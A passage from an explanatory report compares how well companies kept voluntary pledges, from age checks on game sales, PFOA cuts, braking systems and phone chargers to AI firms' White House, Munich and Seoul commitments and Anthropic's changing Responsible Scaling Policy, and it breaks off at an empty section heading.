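With a speed of 1.5, that means a risk between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the developers as a group do better by skipping precautions, and above it they tend to choose safety without outside pressure.

Punishing everyone who skips precautions would help when the risk is moderate but would slow useful work when the risk is low. In Han and colleagues' model, developers can instead agree beforehand to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that refuses can skip precautions without penalty. If a developer agrees and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. In some of the cases Han and colleagues examined, the penalty cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, slower than a careful rival. With such penalties, voluntary commitments led to good results for the developers as a group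 in all the short races studied.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Cheating has to be visible, and someone has to be willing and able to punish it. A rival that punishes a cheater also slows itself down, so it may prefer to leave the punishing to others. The model also assumes that a disaster destroys only the developer's own winnings. If a disaster could hurt other people too, skipping precautions would look much less attractive even at low risk. Before 2002, Responsible Care had no independent checks and the association had never expelled anyone, so the model is no reason to expect a code of that kind to work.

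### How much a signature reveals

Scholars still disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers consider the programmes quite effective, while others argue "with equal conviction" that they are useless or harmful. Real differences between programmes probably explain part of the disagreement. The fact that a firm has signed a code therefore tells a regulator little about how the firm will behave. The regulator should also ask who else signed and who will check compliance.

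The case for outside checks is reasonably strong but mostly indirect. It rests on the contrast between ISO 14001 and the early Responsible Care, Short and Toffel's finding about inspections, and the Gujarat experiment, which tested better auditing of legal limits rather than voluntary promises. No one has randomly assigned independent inspectors to some members of a voluntary code and compared them with the other members.

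Plants certified under ISO 14001 obeyed air pollution law better than uncertified plants. This result supports using a voluntary standard alongside a law, but it does not show that a promise can replace one, because it gives no evidence of how the plants would have behaved without the law.

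## What did the promises that were kept have in common?

Signing a promise is a poor predictor of whether a company will keep it, so the terms of the promise and the pressures on the company probably matter more. Three American promises that companies largely kept give some idea of what helps, and two European promises with worse results help rule out some of the simpler explanations.

### Selling violent games to teenagers

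American video games carry voluntary age ratings. An M, for "Mature", means a game may be suitable for people aged 17 and over. Large shops have policies against selling M-rated games to younger teenagers without a parent present. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the FTC began sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to check whether cashiers followed these policies.

| Year of test | Teenagers able to buy an M-rated game |
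|---|---|
| 2000 | 84% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The first survey result left retailers "unpleasantly surprised", according to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reported that by 2008 shops were turning away four in five teenagers who tried to buy Mature games.

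Large chains did better than smaller sellers. In 2006 the FTC found that national sellers sold the games to 35 per cent of its undercover shoppers, compared with 63 per cent for regional and local sellers. A chain can train all its cashiers the same way, and has more to lose if the FTC names it. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates the games, also sends undercover shoppers to member stores twice a year, so a chain can learn of a problem before the government does.

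In 2012 the FTC also sent teenagers to buy other products. They managed to buy tickets to R-rated films in 24 per cent of attempts, R-rated DVDs in 30 per cent, and music CDs with a warning label in 47 per cent. The discount chain Target kept its promise not to sell them M-rated games in all 37 attempts, but broke a very similar promise about R-rated DVDs in 51 per cent of attempts. The FTC did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that game sellers had felt more political pressure, because several states had passed laws against selling violent games to minors.

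Refusing a sale costs a shop very little, and a parent may come back and buy the game anyway. The tests also covered only games sold in shops, not games that teenagers download.

### Eight chemical makers and PFOA

PFOA is a chemical that companies used to make non-stick coatings and similar products. It breaks down very slowly and builds up in people's blood. In January 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked eight large companies to cut the PFOA in their emissions and products by 95 per cent by 2010, and to work toward eliminating it by 2015. All eight agreed within two months, and each published a progress report every year.

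The companies all state that they met the goals, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme. Some took longer than others. In its interim results, the EPA named only four of the eight (Daikin, DuPont, 3M and Solvay Solexis) as having made the 95 per cent cut due by 2010 (ISHN, *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*). In the final public reports on American operations, which the EPA (2017) summarised, three companies gave figures showing no remaining emissions. The entries for the other five state only that they met the goals, although companies also gave the agency confidential details.

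There was some reason to doubt the companies' word. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues report in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* that the EPA had recently penalised DuPont for failing to report information about PFOA's risks between 1981 and 2001. DuPont paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.2 million on environmental projects. In 2006, 3M paid $1.5 million over similar allegations without admitting them.

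Blood tests provide better evidence. *Trends in the Regulation of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* reports that levels of PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, fell in Americans' blood after companies phased them out. The decline supports the claim that companies made large cuts, but it can't show whether each of the eight companies met its target. 3M had also begun withdrawing from PFOS before the programme started.

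Most of the companies kept their promise by switching to other chemicals, and the rest left the business. One replacement was GenX. The EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for GenX Chemicals* (2023) found that GenX persists in the environment about as long as PFOA and spreads more easily, though it seems to build up less in people. In animal studies, it harmed the liver, kidneys and immune system.

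It has been hard to judge whether GenX is safer than PFOA. In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose for GenX that was much lower than its figure for PFOA at the time, as Food Packaging Forum pointed out. But the agency's 2024 drinking water limits are stricter for PFOA (4 parts per trillion) than for GenX (10). In May 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the GenX limit, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Jones (2026) found in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that the proposal was still not final on 21 November.

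*Regrettable for whom?* argues that the switch to GenX was foreseeable because the law left gaps in what anyone had to find out about a new chemical. The companies had promised to stop using PFOA, but not other persistent chemicals. They kept that promise, which probably reduced people's exposure to PFOA, but a regulator that wanted cleaner water in general got less than it might have hoped for.

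### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95 per cent of the light vehicles they made for the American market by the production year ending in August 2023. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

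NHTSA and IIHS published each carmaker's progress every year. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* shows that two years after the promise, half of the carmakers were still fitting the brakes to no more than half of their vehicles. Four carmakers had met the target by August 2019, ten by 2020, 12 by 2021 and 15 by 2022. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that the remaining five had met it on time.

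Several carmakers left much of the work until the end. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler vehicles, raised the share of its vehicles with autobrake from 43 per cent in 2021 to 96 per cent a year later, according to Autobody News' *3 More Automakers Fulfill Pledge to Make Autobrake Nearly Universal*. General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent in the final year, and Porsche from 70 to 96. In 2020, five carmakers were still below half, and an observer might have predicted failure.

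The promise required only modest braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour. Carmakers certified their own systems and reported what percentage of their cars had them, though anyone could buy one of the cars and test it. In 2023 NHTSA proposed requiring cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 50 miles per hour. The agency adopted a demanding rule the following year, and the carmakers' main trade body challenged it in court.

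The wording also allowed a carmaker to meet the target while leaving the system out of most of its heavier vehicles. Carmakers had until the production year starting in September 2025 to fit it to 95 per cent of all their vehicles, including large pickups weighing 8,500 to 10,000 pounds. General Motors had already reached 95 per cent overall in 2023, while fitting the system to only 6 per cent of these heavier vehicles.

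IIHS expected the promise to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on its finding that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes. That estimate may be too high, because some carmakers would have fitted the systems anyway. Tesla already had them on every vehicle in 2018, and carmakers had a commercial reason to add them because IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports gave better ratings to cars with good braking systems.

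### One charger for every phone

Before 2009 Europeans used more than 30 kinds of mobile phone charger, so people often had to buy a new one with each phone. In March 2009 the European Commission told manufacturers to agree on a common standard or face a law, according to EUbusiness' *A common European mobile phone charger* (2011). They signed an agreement in June. Fourteen companies eventually joined, and the original signatories made about 90 per cent of the phones sold in the EU (Oireachtas 2013, a record of the Irish parliament).

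In the European Commission's *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009), the companies promised that by the end of 2011 all their new models would work with a charger using the Micro-USB connector. But the MoU let a company comply by making an adaptor available, so Apple could keep its own connector and sell an adaptor separately. The trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2014) defended leaving adaptors out of the box by saying that these phones already came with a cable that fitted their charger.

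The agreement did much of what it was supposed to do. By 2021 the Commission counted only three main kinds of charger. But iPhone owners still couldn't use most other people's cables, and the agreement did little to reduce waste, since companies could still pack a new charger with every phone. After it expired in 2014, the Commission tried to arrange another voluntary deal. The industry offered one in 2018, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018) called the first agreement "highly effective". The EU passed a law instead, and since the end of 2024 new phones sold there have had to use USB-C.

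### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that the average new car its members sold in 2008 would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, down from about 186 in 1995. The promise had a numerical target, a deadline and yearly monitoring, and the European Commission had threatened to legislate, so it looked as strong as the promise on braking.

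ACEA missed the target. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) put the 2008 average at 152.3 grams, so carmakers had made about three-quarters of the promised cut.

The interim target gave little warning that the association would miss the final one. The association had promised to try to reach 165–170 grams by 2003, and it easily beat that with 162.5. Emissions had been falling by about 3 grams a year and needed to fall by 4.5 grams a year to reach 140 by 2008, but they fell by only about 2 grams a year.

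*Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) uses the archives of the French carmaker PSA to trace how the companies came to sign. They had first offered a much smaller cut. At a workshop in February 1998, the Commission presented options for a law that included fines and sales bans, and made clear that it would accept nothing weaker than 140 grams. The companies also feared that the European Parliament, which had mentioned 90 grams, would make any law stricter. Within three weeks, ACEA offered 140 grams.

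The companies never decided who would make the cuts. In 1995 the average Fiat emitted 169 grams and the average Daimler-Benz 227, so the makers of small cars would have had to go well below 140 to make up for the makers of large ones, which they refused to do. The Commission's competition department had also said that it would be illegal for the companies to divide the target among themselves. ACEA then gave the Commission only pooled figures, partly because German carmakers feared that company results would expose them as "black sheep". WRI's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* objected that investors could not tell which companies were falling behind either.

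This encouraged free-riding, because a manufacturer that sold more large, profitable cars kept all the extra profit. *Voluntary agreement of Swiss car importers* suggests that a similar problem contributed to the failure of a Swiss promise on car emissions.

Pooling can't be the whole explanation, though. Japanese and Korean carmakers made collective promises to reach 140 grams by 2009 and came very close, at 142.6 and 141.8. The recession helped them by pushing buyers towards smaller cars, but it helped European carmakers too, and they were still at 145.1 that year, a year after their own deadline.

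The threat of a law was also weaker than it looked. In its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999), the European Commission said it would propose a law if ACEA failed, unless it was satisfied that the causes were outside ACEA's control. Carmakers could therefore point to customers who wanted bigger cars. Transport & Environment noted in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that failure was already clear by 2006. The law that followed set a target of 130 grams but did not fully apply until 2015, so breaking the promise gave the industry several more years.

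The law gave each manufacturer its own target, let heavier cars emit more, and set fines for manufacturers that missed their targets. Emissions fell by almost 12 grams between 2007 and 2009, while the EU was preparing and passing the law. That was as much as in the previous seven years. High oil prices, new car taxes and the recession explain some of this fall.

### Six possible predictors

These cases suggest six factors that might make companies more likely to keep a promise. The cases were hand-picked after their outcomes were known. With six factors and only five cases, some combination will always fit, so the table is only a starting point.

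| | Game ratings | PFOA | Braking | Chargers | Car emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Largely kept | Kept, according to the companies | Kept | Kept to the letter | Broken |
| Low cost relative to profit | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No |
| A number and a date | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside measurement | Yes | Little | Partly | Partly | Yes, but only of the average |
| Few firms | No | Yes (8) | Fairly (20) | Fairly (14) | Yes (about ten) |
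| Credible legal backstop | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slow |
| No advantage to the first firm that defects | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Cost is the explanation that best fits which promises were kept. Many of the companies that broke the emissions promise, including BMW, Ford and Volkswagen, later kept the one on braking, so carmakers' honesty probably doesn't explain the difference. Fitting a basic braking system made a car easier to sell, whereas cutting average emissions meant selling fewer large cars or spending heavily on engines. But companies also broke some inexpensive promises, such as Safe Harbor's simple rule about naming a complaints body. The pandemic pledge was expensive, yet the large companies mostly kept it for the few months it lasted.

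Including a number and a date in a promise makes it easier to prove that a company failed, but there is weaker evidence that it helps the company succeed. ACEA's promise had both, as did Verizon's promise to bring fibre to every home in New York City, and both promises were broken. Shops cut sales of M-rated games to teenagers without a numerical target or a deadline. Deadlines do seem to prompt slow companies to act, as they did with Stellantis and with the online advertisers in August 2011.

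Outside measurement probably works better when it identifies individual companies. The FTC published results for each chain, and the FCC did something similar for phone usage alerts, whereas an average could conceal how individual ACEA members performed. The European hate speech code is an exception, because platforms' results got worse after 2020 even though the Commission published them individually. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because a promise that nobody measures is hard to count as kept.

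The number of firms seems to matter least. The four mobile carriers were slow to stop selling customers' locations, while the more than 700 signatories of the pandemic pledge kept it fairly well. But a small group may find it easier to divide a collective target among its members. The Korean carmakers' association, which came within 2 grams of its target, had only four members, according to DieselNet.

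Legal threats are good at getting companies to sign promises. They produced the charger agreement in three months and the emissions promise in three weeks. It is less certain that they get companies to keep those promises. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law against selling violent games to minors, which removed most of the legal threat to game sellers, yet the sellers' record was just as good a year later. By then age checks at the till may have become routine. Google's supervised cookie commitments are better evidence that a legal threat helps, although the limit that would have cost Google the most never took effect. Comparisons of firms that did and did not sign environmental codes also suggest that inspections help.

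Promises are harder to keep when a company that breaks one can take business from its rivals. This was a serious problem for the carmakers' emissions promise and a minor one for game shops, where a refused customer could go to the next shop but each sale was worth little. The eight companies in the PFOA programme gave up the chemical even though companies outside it could go on making and importing it. The EPA did not restrict imports of many products containing such chemicals until 2020, with a rule it said would level the playing field (ITRC's *PFAS reductions and alternative PFAS formulations*). But the eight companies had substitutes to sell, and people living near DuPont's plant had already shown that PFOA could lead to expensive lawsuits.

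## How much of what they promised governments have AI companies carried out?

AI companies have mostly carried out their promises to describe their products and join industry groups, and most of the larger ones have published the safety policies they promised. There is much less public evidence that they have secured their models against theft or shared what they know with governments. They never promised to report publicly on most of these things, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without saying so.

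### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons or hack computers;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
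3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need in order to copy it;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, for example by adding hidden watermarks;
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
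8. develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand the technology.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues took effect. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop found that only a handful of the companies would say publicly whether they were sticking to the commitments. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

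For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, four researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording. They scored each of the 16 companies on every item, for a total of 480 scores, by searching only the company's own publications for evidence that it had done what the item described by the end of 2024.

On average, the companies passed about 53 per cent of the items. The paper and its abstracts give 52, 53 and 54 per cent in different places. The listed company scores average 52.5, but the averages for groups of companies are consistent with an overall average of 53.3, so the list probably contains a misprint. OpenAI did best, passing 25 of the 30 items, or 83 per cent. Apple passed four, or 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

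The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of that gap. The researchers suspect the commitments suited those companies' businesses better. Every company signed essentially the same text, including some that largely did not develop models and so had few model weights to protect. The six highest scorers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for developers of advanced AI. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 per cent.

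The scores for individual items varied even more than those for companies.

| What the company had to show | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
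| It tests for all the dangers listed in the commitments | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

The items that nearly every company passed were the easiest. One was disclosing what a model can do, which a company that sells a model has to tell its customers anyway. All 16 passed the item on joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Membership did not count as evidence that companies told each other about risks, and fewer than half passed the item on doing so.

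The commitment on watermarks had the highest average, 92 per cent, but this figure is misleading because it includes full marks for the half of the companies that made no models that produce sound or pictures. The other eight still did well, averaging 84 per cent. Without the automatic full marks, the average for all the commitments would fall to about 50 per cent.

Companies' average score was lowest on protecting model weights, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) passed only two of the three items.

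### What the scores can't tell

A company scored zero if it disclosed nothing, so some of the eleven that scored zero on security may have protected their model weights well.

Companies averaged 34 per cent on the promise about reporting flaws, and half of them scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for these results, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it. Salesforce, for instance, cited its reward programme as evidence that it had kept this promise, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

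The researchers were generous in other ways, giving companies credit for steps in the right direction even if the same company was also doing something that worked against those steps. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low, and it does not settle whether Griffin was right to predict in 2023 that companies would break these promises.

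The scores also do not show what the commitments changed, because the researchers did not compare the signatories with other companies or with their own conduct before 2023. In its reply to an inquiry, published by the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, Google described its commitments as building on work it had begun in 2014. Some of that work would surely have continued without the White House commitments.

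In its reply, Google also listed new promises as progress on old ones. Under information sharing, it cited another set of commitments it had signed in Seoul, and under watermarks, an elections accord it had joined in Munich. Signing a new promise does not carry out an earlier one, though it may lead to action later.

### The Munich accord on elections

Technology companies announced the Munich accord in February 2024, early in a year when many countries held elections. They promised to help stop people from using AI to deceive voters, for example by labelling fake recordings of candidates. The eight commitments included assessing their models for such risks, detecting deceptive content, working with outside experts, and telling the public what they were doing. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that such different companies signed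 partly because the accord was vague and not binding.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked the Munich accord's 27 signatories what they had done. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), combines their replies with two earlier sets of reports, one for Senator Mark Warner and one for the accord's website. The center also asked some signatories about the White House commitments, but its published ratings cover only the Munich accord.

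About 85 per cent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent a report to the website, and only 12 replied to the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Across the three sets of reports, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. Some responses were of little use. For example, X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, but did not explain what the teams did.

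These ratings measure how well companies reported on their work rather than how well they did it. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers accepted whatever the companies told them. They gave the lowest rating only when a company reported nothing about a commitment. In about two-thirds of these cases the company had sent no report, and in the rest its report didn't mention the commitment.

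Google's example shows how much this method depends on what a company writes. The reviewers judged that Google had only partly met its promise to educate the public when they relied on one general sentence in its report for the website, but that it had fully met the promise when they relied on its more detailed letter to Warner.

The companies were not obliged to answer any particular inquiry, but they had promised to be open with the public, so their silence counts against them on that point. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election, but nobody knows whether the accord contributed to that outcome.

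### The Seoul commitments

The promise AI companies made in Seoul is much easier to check, because it had a deadline and required them to publish something. In May 2024, 16 companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Another four companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

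In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company also promised that its framework would set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. In the extreme, a company that could not do so would not develop or release the model at all.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows which of the 20 had published.

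| Status in early 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (draft only) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, including all the leading American developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had one when they signed, so the promise probably had more effect on companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published theirs in the last days before the summit.

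xAI is the clearest example of a company that kept the promise late. Its draft appeared on the day of the deadline and applied only to future models. The company planned to revise it within three months, but took until 20 August 2025 to produce a finished version.

IBM and Samsung each produced a document that was not quite what the company had promised. IBM's summarised how it already managed AI, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

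The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger AI safety, applied a stricter test. It judged that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise by the deadline, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

Few of the companies that missed the deadline seem to have published a framework since. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight companies without one, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (renamed Z.ai) had not published one nearly 16 months after the deadline.

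Some of these companies had less reason to write a framework. The Seoul text defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But Mistral and Z.ai have continued to release large models. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give regulators a framework. Mistral may therefore have a framework that it hasn't published, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

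### Frameworks that are hard to violate

A company that published a framework kept the clearest part of the Seoul promise. It is harder to establish whether the company then follows the framework. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to find out what the 12 published frameworks committed companies to do. They scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

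The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The companies never promised to match the nuclear industry, so these low scores don't show that they broke promises. The scores also measure what the documents committed companies to do, not what the companies did.

The Seoul promise specified that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any way to measure them.

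Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards if a model creates a "severe" risk of helping amateurs make a biological weapon. In a test, 30 per cent of amateurs complete a key laboratory step without the model and 40 per cent complete it with the model's help. The company decides that the risk is not severe and releases the model without the extra safeguards. Critics may disagree, but they can't show that the company broke its promise. They could have shown this with the same test if the framework had required safeguards for any increase above five percentage points.

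Stelling and colleagues found other wording that makes the promises hard to check. Companies tended to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured the risk from their models relative to what competitors had released, so their standards could fall if their competitors' did.

Companies could already be more precise. A framework that combined the strongest commitment any of the 12 companies made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Some vagueness is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly which tests or safeguards the next generation of models will need. But a California law now gives companies another reason to avoid precise wording, because it lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

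The Seoul text also allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained what they changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions appeared to weaken commitments without a clear justification. Unless companies list and explain their changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is a sensible update or a weakened commitment.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

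The best-known dispute over whether an AI company broke a promise to a government is about Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, then its most capable, to developers and paying customers on 25 March 2025, and made it free within days. It had not yet published a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. In Seoul it had promised again to report on its models' abilities and limits, and to be open about how it was carrying out its other commitments.

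When critics complained, Google replied that the release was "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. A short model card followed on 16 April, three weeks after the release, but critics thought it contained too little about the safety tests. Google published a fuller account at the end of the month.

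In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British politicians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Both sides had a case. Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for reporting on a model. Google did not declare Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available until June, two months after the model card appeared, so by Google's own definition the report was early. But publishing safety tests is meant to let people judge a model before they depend on it, and anyone could use this one while the report was missing. It is fairest to say that Google kept its promise to report, but late, and the evidence does not show that it skipped the tests.

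Definitions caused a similar problem at OpenAI. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. If a promise to report on every important model doesn't define "important", the company can decide which models qualify.

### Which promises companies carried out most

Audits from 2026 suggest that companies are still better at publishing policies than at showing they follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but that most measures to manage AI risk were still voluntary.

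The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies in June 2026. Anthropic got a C-plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades reflect what the experts thought companies should be doing, so they don't measure how many promises the companies kept. Two of the nine, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed the Seoul commitments.

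The institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, meaning most of their specific measures were in operation. For Anthropic, it cited the company's own answer to a survey. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs, although OpenAI had published its first framework in 2023. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify what companies told it.

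Companies had also made some progress on sharing information. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what. Companies still shared information less consistently with governments. OpenAI regularly published reports on people who misused its models, but it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

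In these audits, companies most often kept promises that took little effort and had visible results, such as describing a model, joining a group or publishing a policy. Those that made image and sound generators also did fairly well on watermarks, for which the industry had agreed on a common technical standard. Public evidence that companies kept their promises is weakest for protecting model weights, watching for insider threats, and giving governments information that the public doesn't have.

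Cost may explain part of this pattern, as it seemed to with the carmakers. Strong security is expensive and can slow down research, while a few people can write a policy document in a few months. But the ranking also reflects what outsiders can see. An inspector with access to the companies might find that some of the zeros for security should be passes, and that some of the published policies have had little influence on anyone's work. The pledges to pause development, which several companies have since weakened, would be even harder to check before a company had to decide whether to stop.

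## What have AI companies done when a commitment became costly?

By the end of 2026, several AI companies had either faced a decision about whether to keep a burdensome pledge or rewritten their pledges before they had to decide. Anthropic openly dropped its best-known promise to pause before the promise came due. OpenAI halted training twice and held back a model it had planned to sell, though apparently no published rule required it to.

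### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels and placed its own models at the time at level 2. Level 3 would include models that made it substantially easier to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to secure its weights so well that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than it could build these safeguards.

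To avoid crossing a danger threshold by accident, Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. If the threshold were at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test, at 396, would trigger the warning before the model reached 600.

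Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not excuse such risk from its own. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster, and its board could amend the policy.

Anthropic wrote the policy for itself but also relied on it in dealings with governments. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic later wrote that the policy helped it meet its White House and Seoul commitments.

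By its own account, Anthropic kept to the details fairly well in the first year. Its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026) lists a few lapses: it finished one set of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and in one area did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these small breaches had created little risk. It also openly announced a change to the policy, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

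The policy required more expensive work in 2025. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. In May, it activated its level 3 safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the clearest case of an AI company doing something costly because an earlier written promise required it.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, a change it called minor. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with standing access to the systems that process model weights. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

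Anthropic's commitment to pause had also come to depend on rivals' conduct well before the company dropped it. Under a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, this clause first appeared in the policy's second version, which took effect in October 2024.

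| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally strong temporary measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | No general duty to pause |
| If a rival is less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not follow its strictest recommendations alone |
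| Preparing for a pause | Plan finances to support one | Prepare "internal stakeholders" for the possibility | No equivalent promise |

### What replaced it

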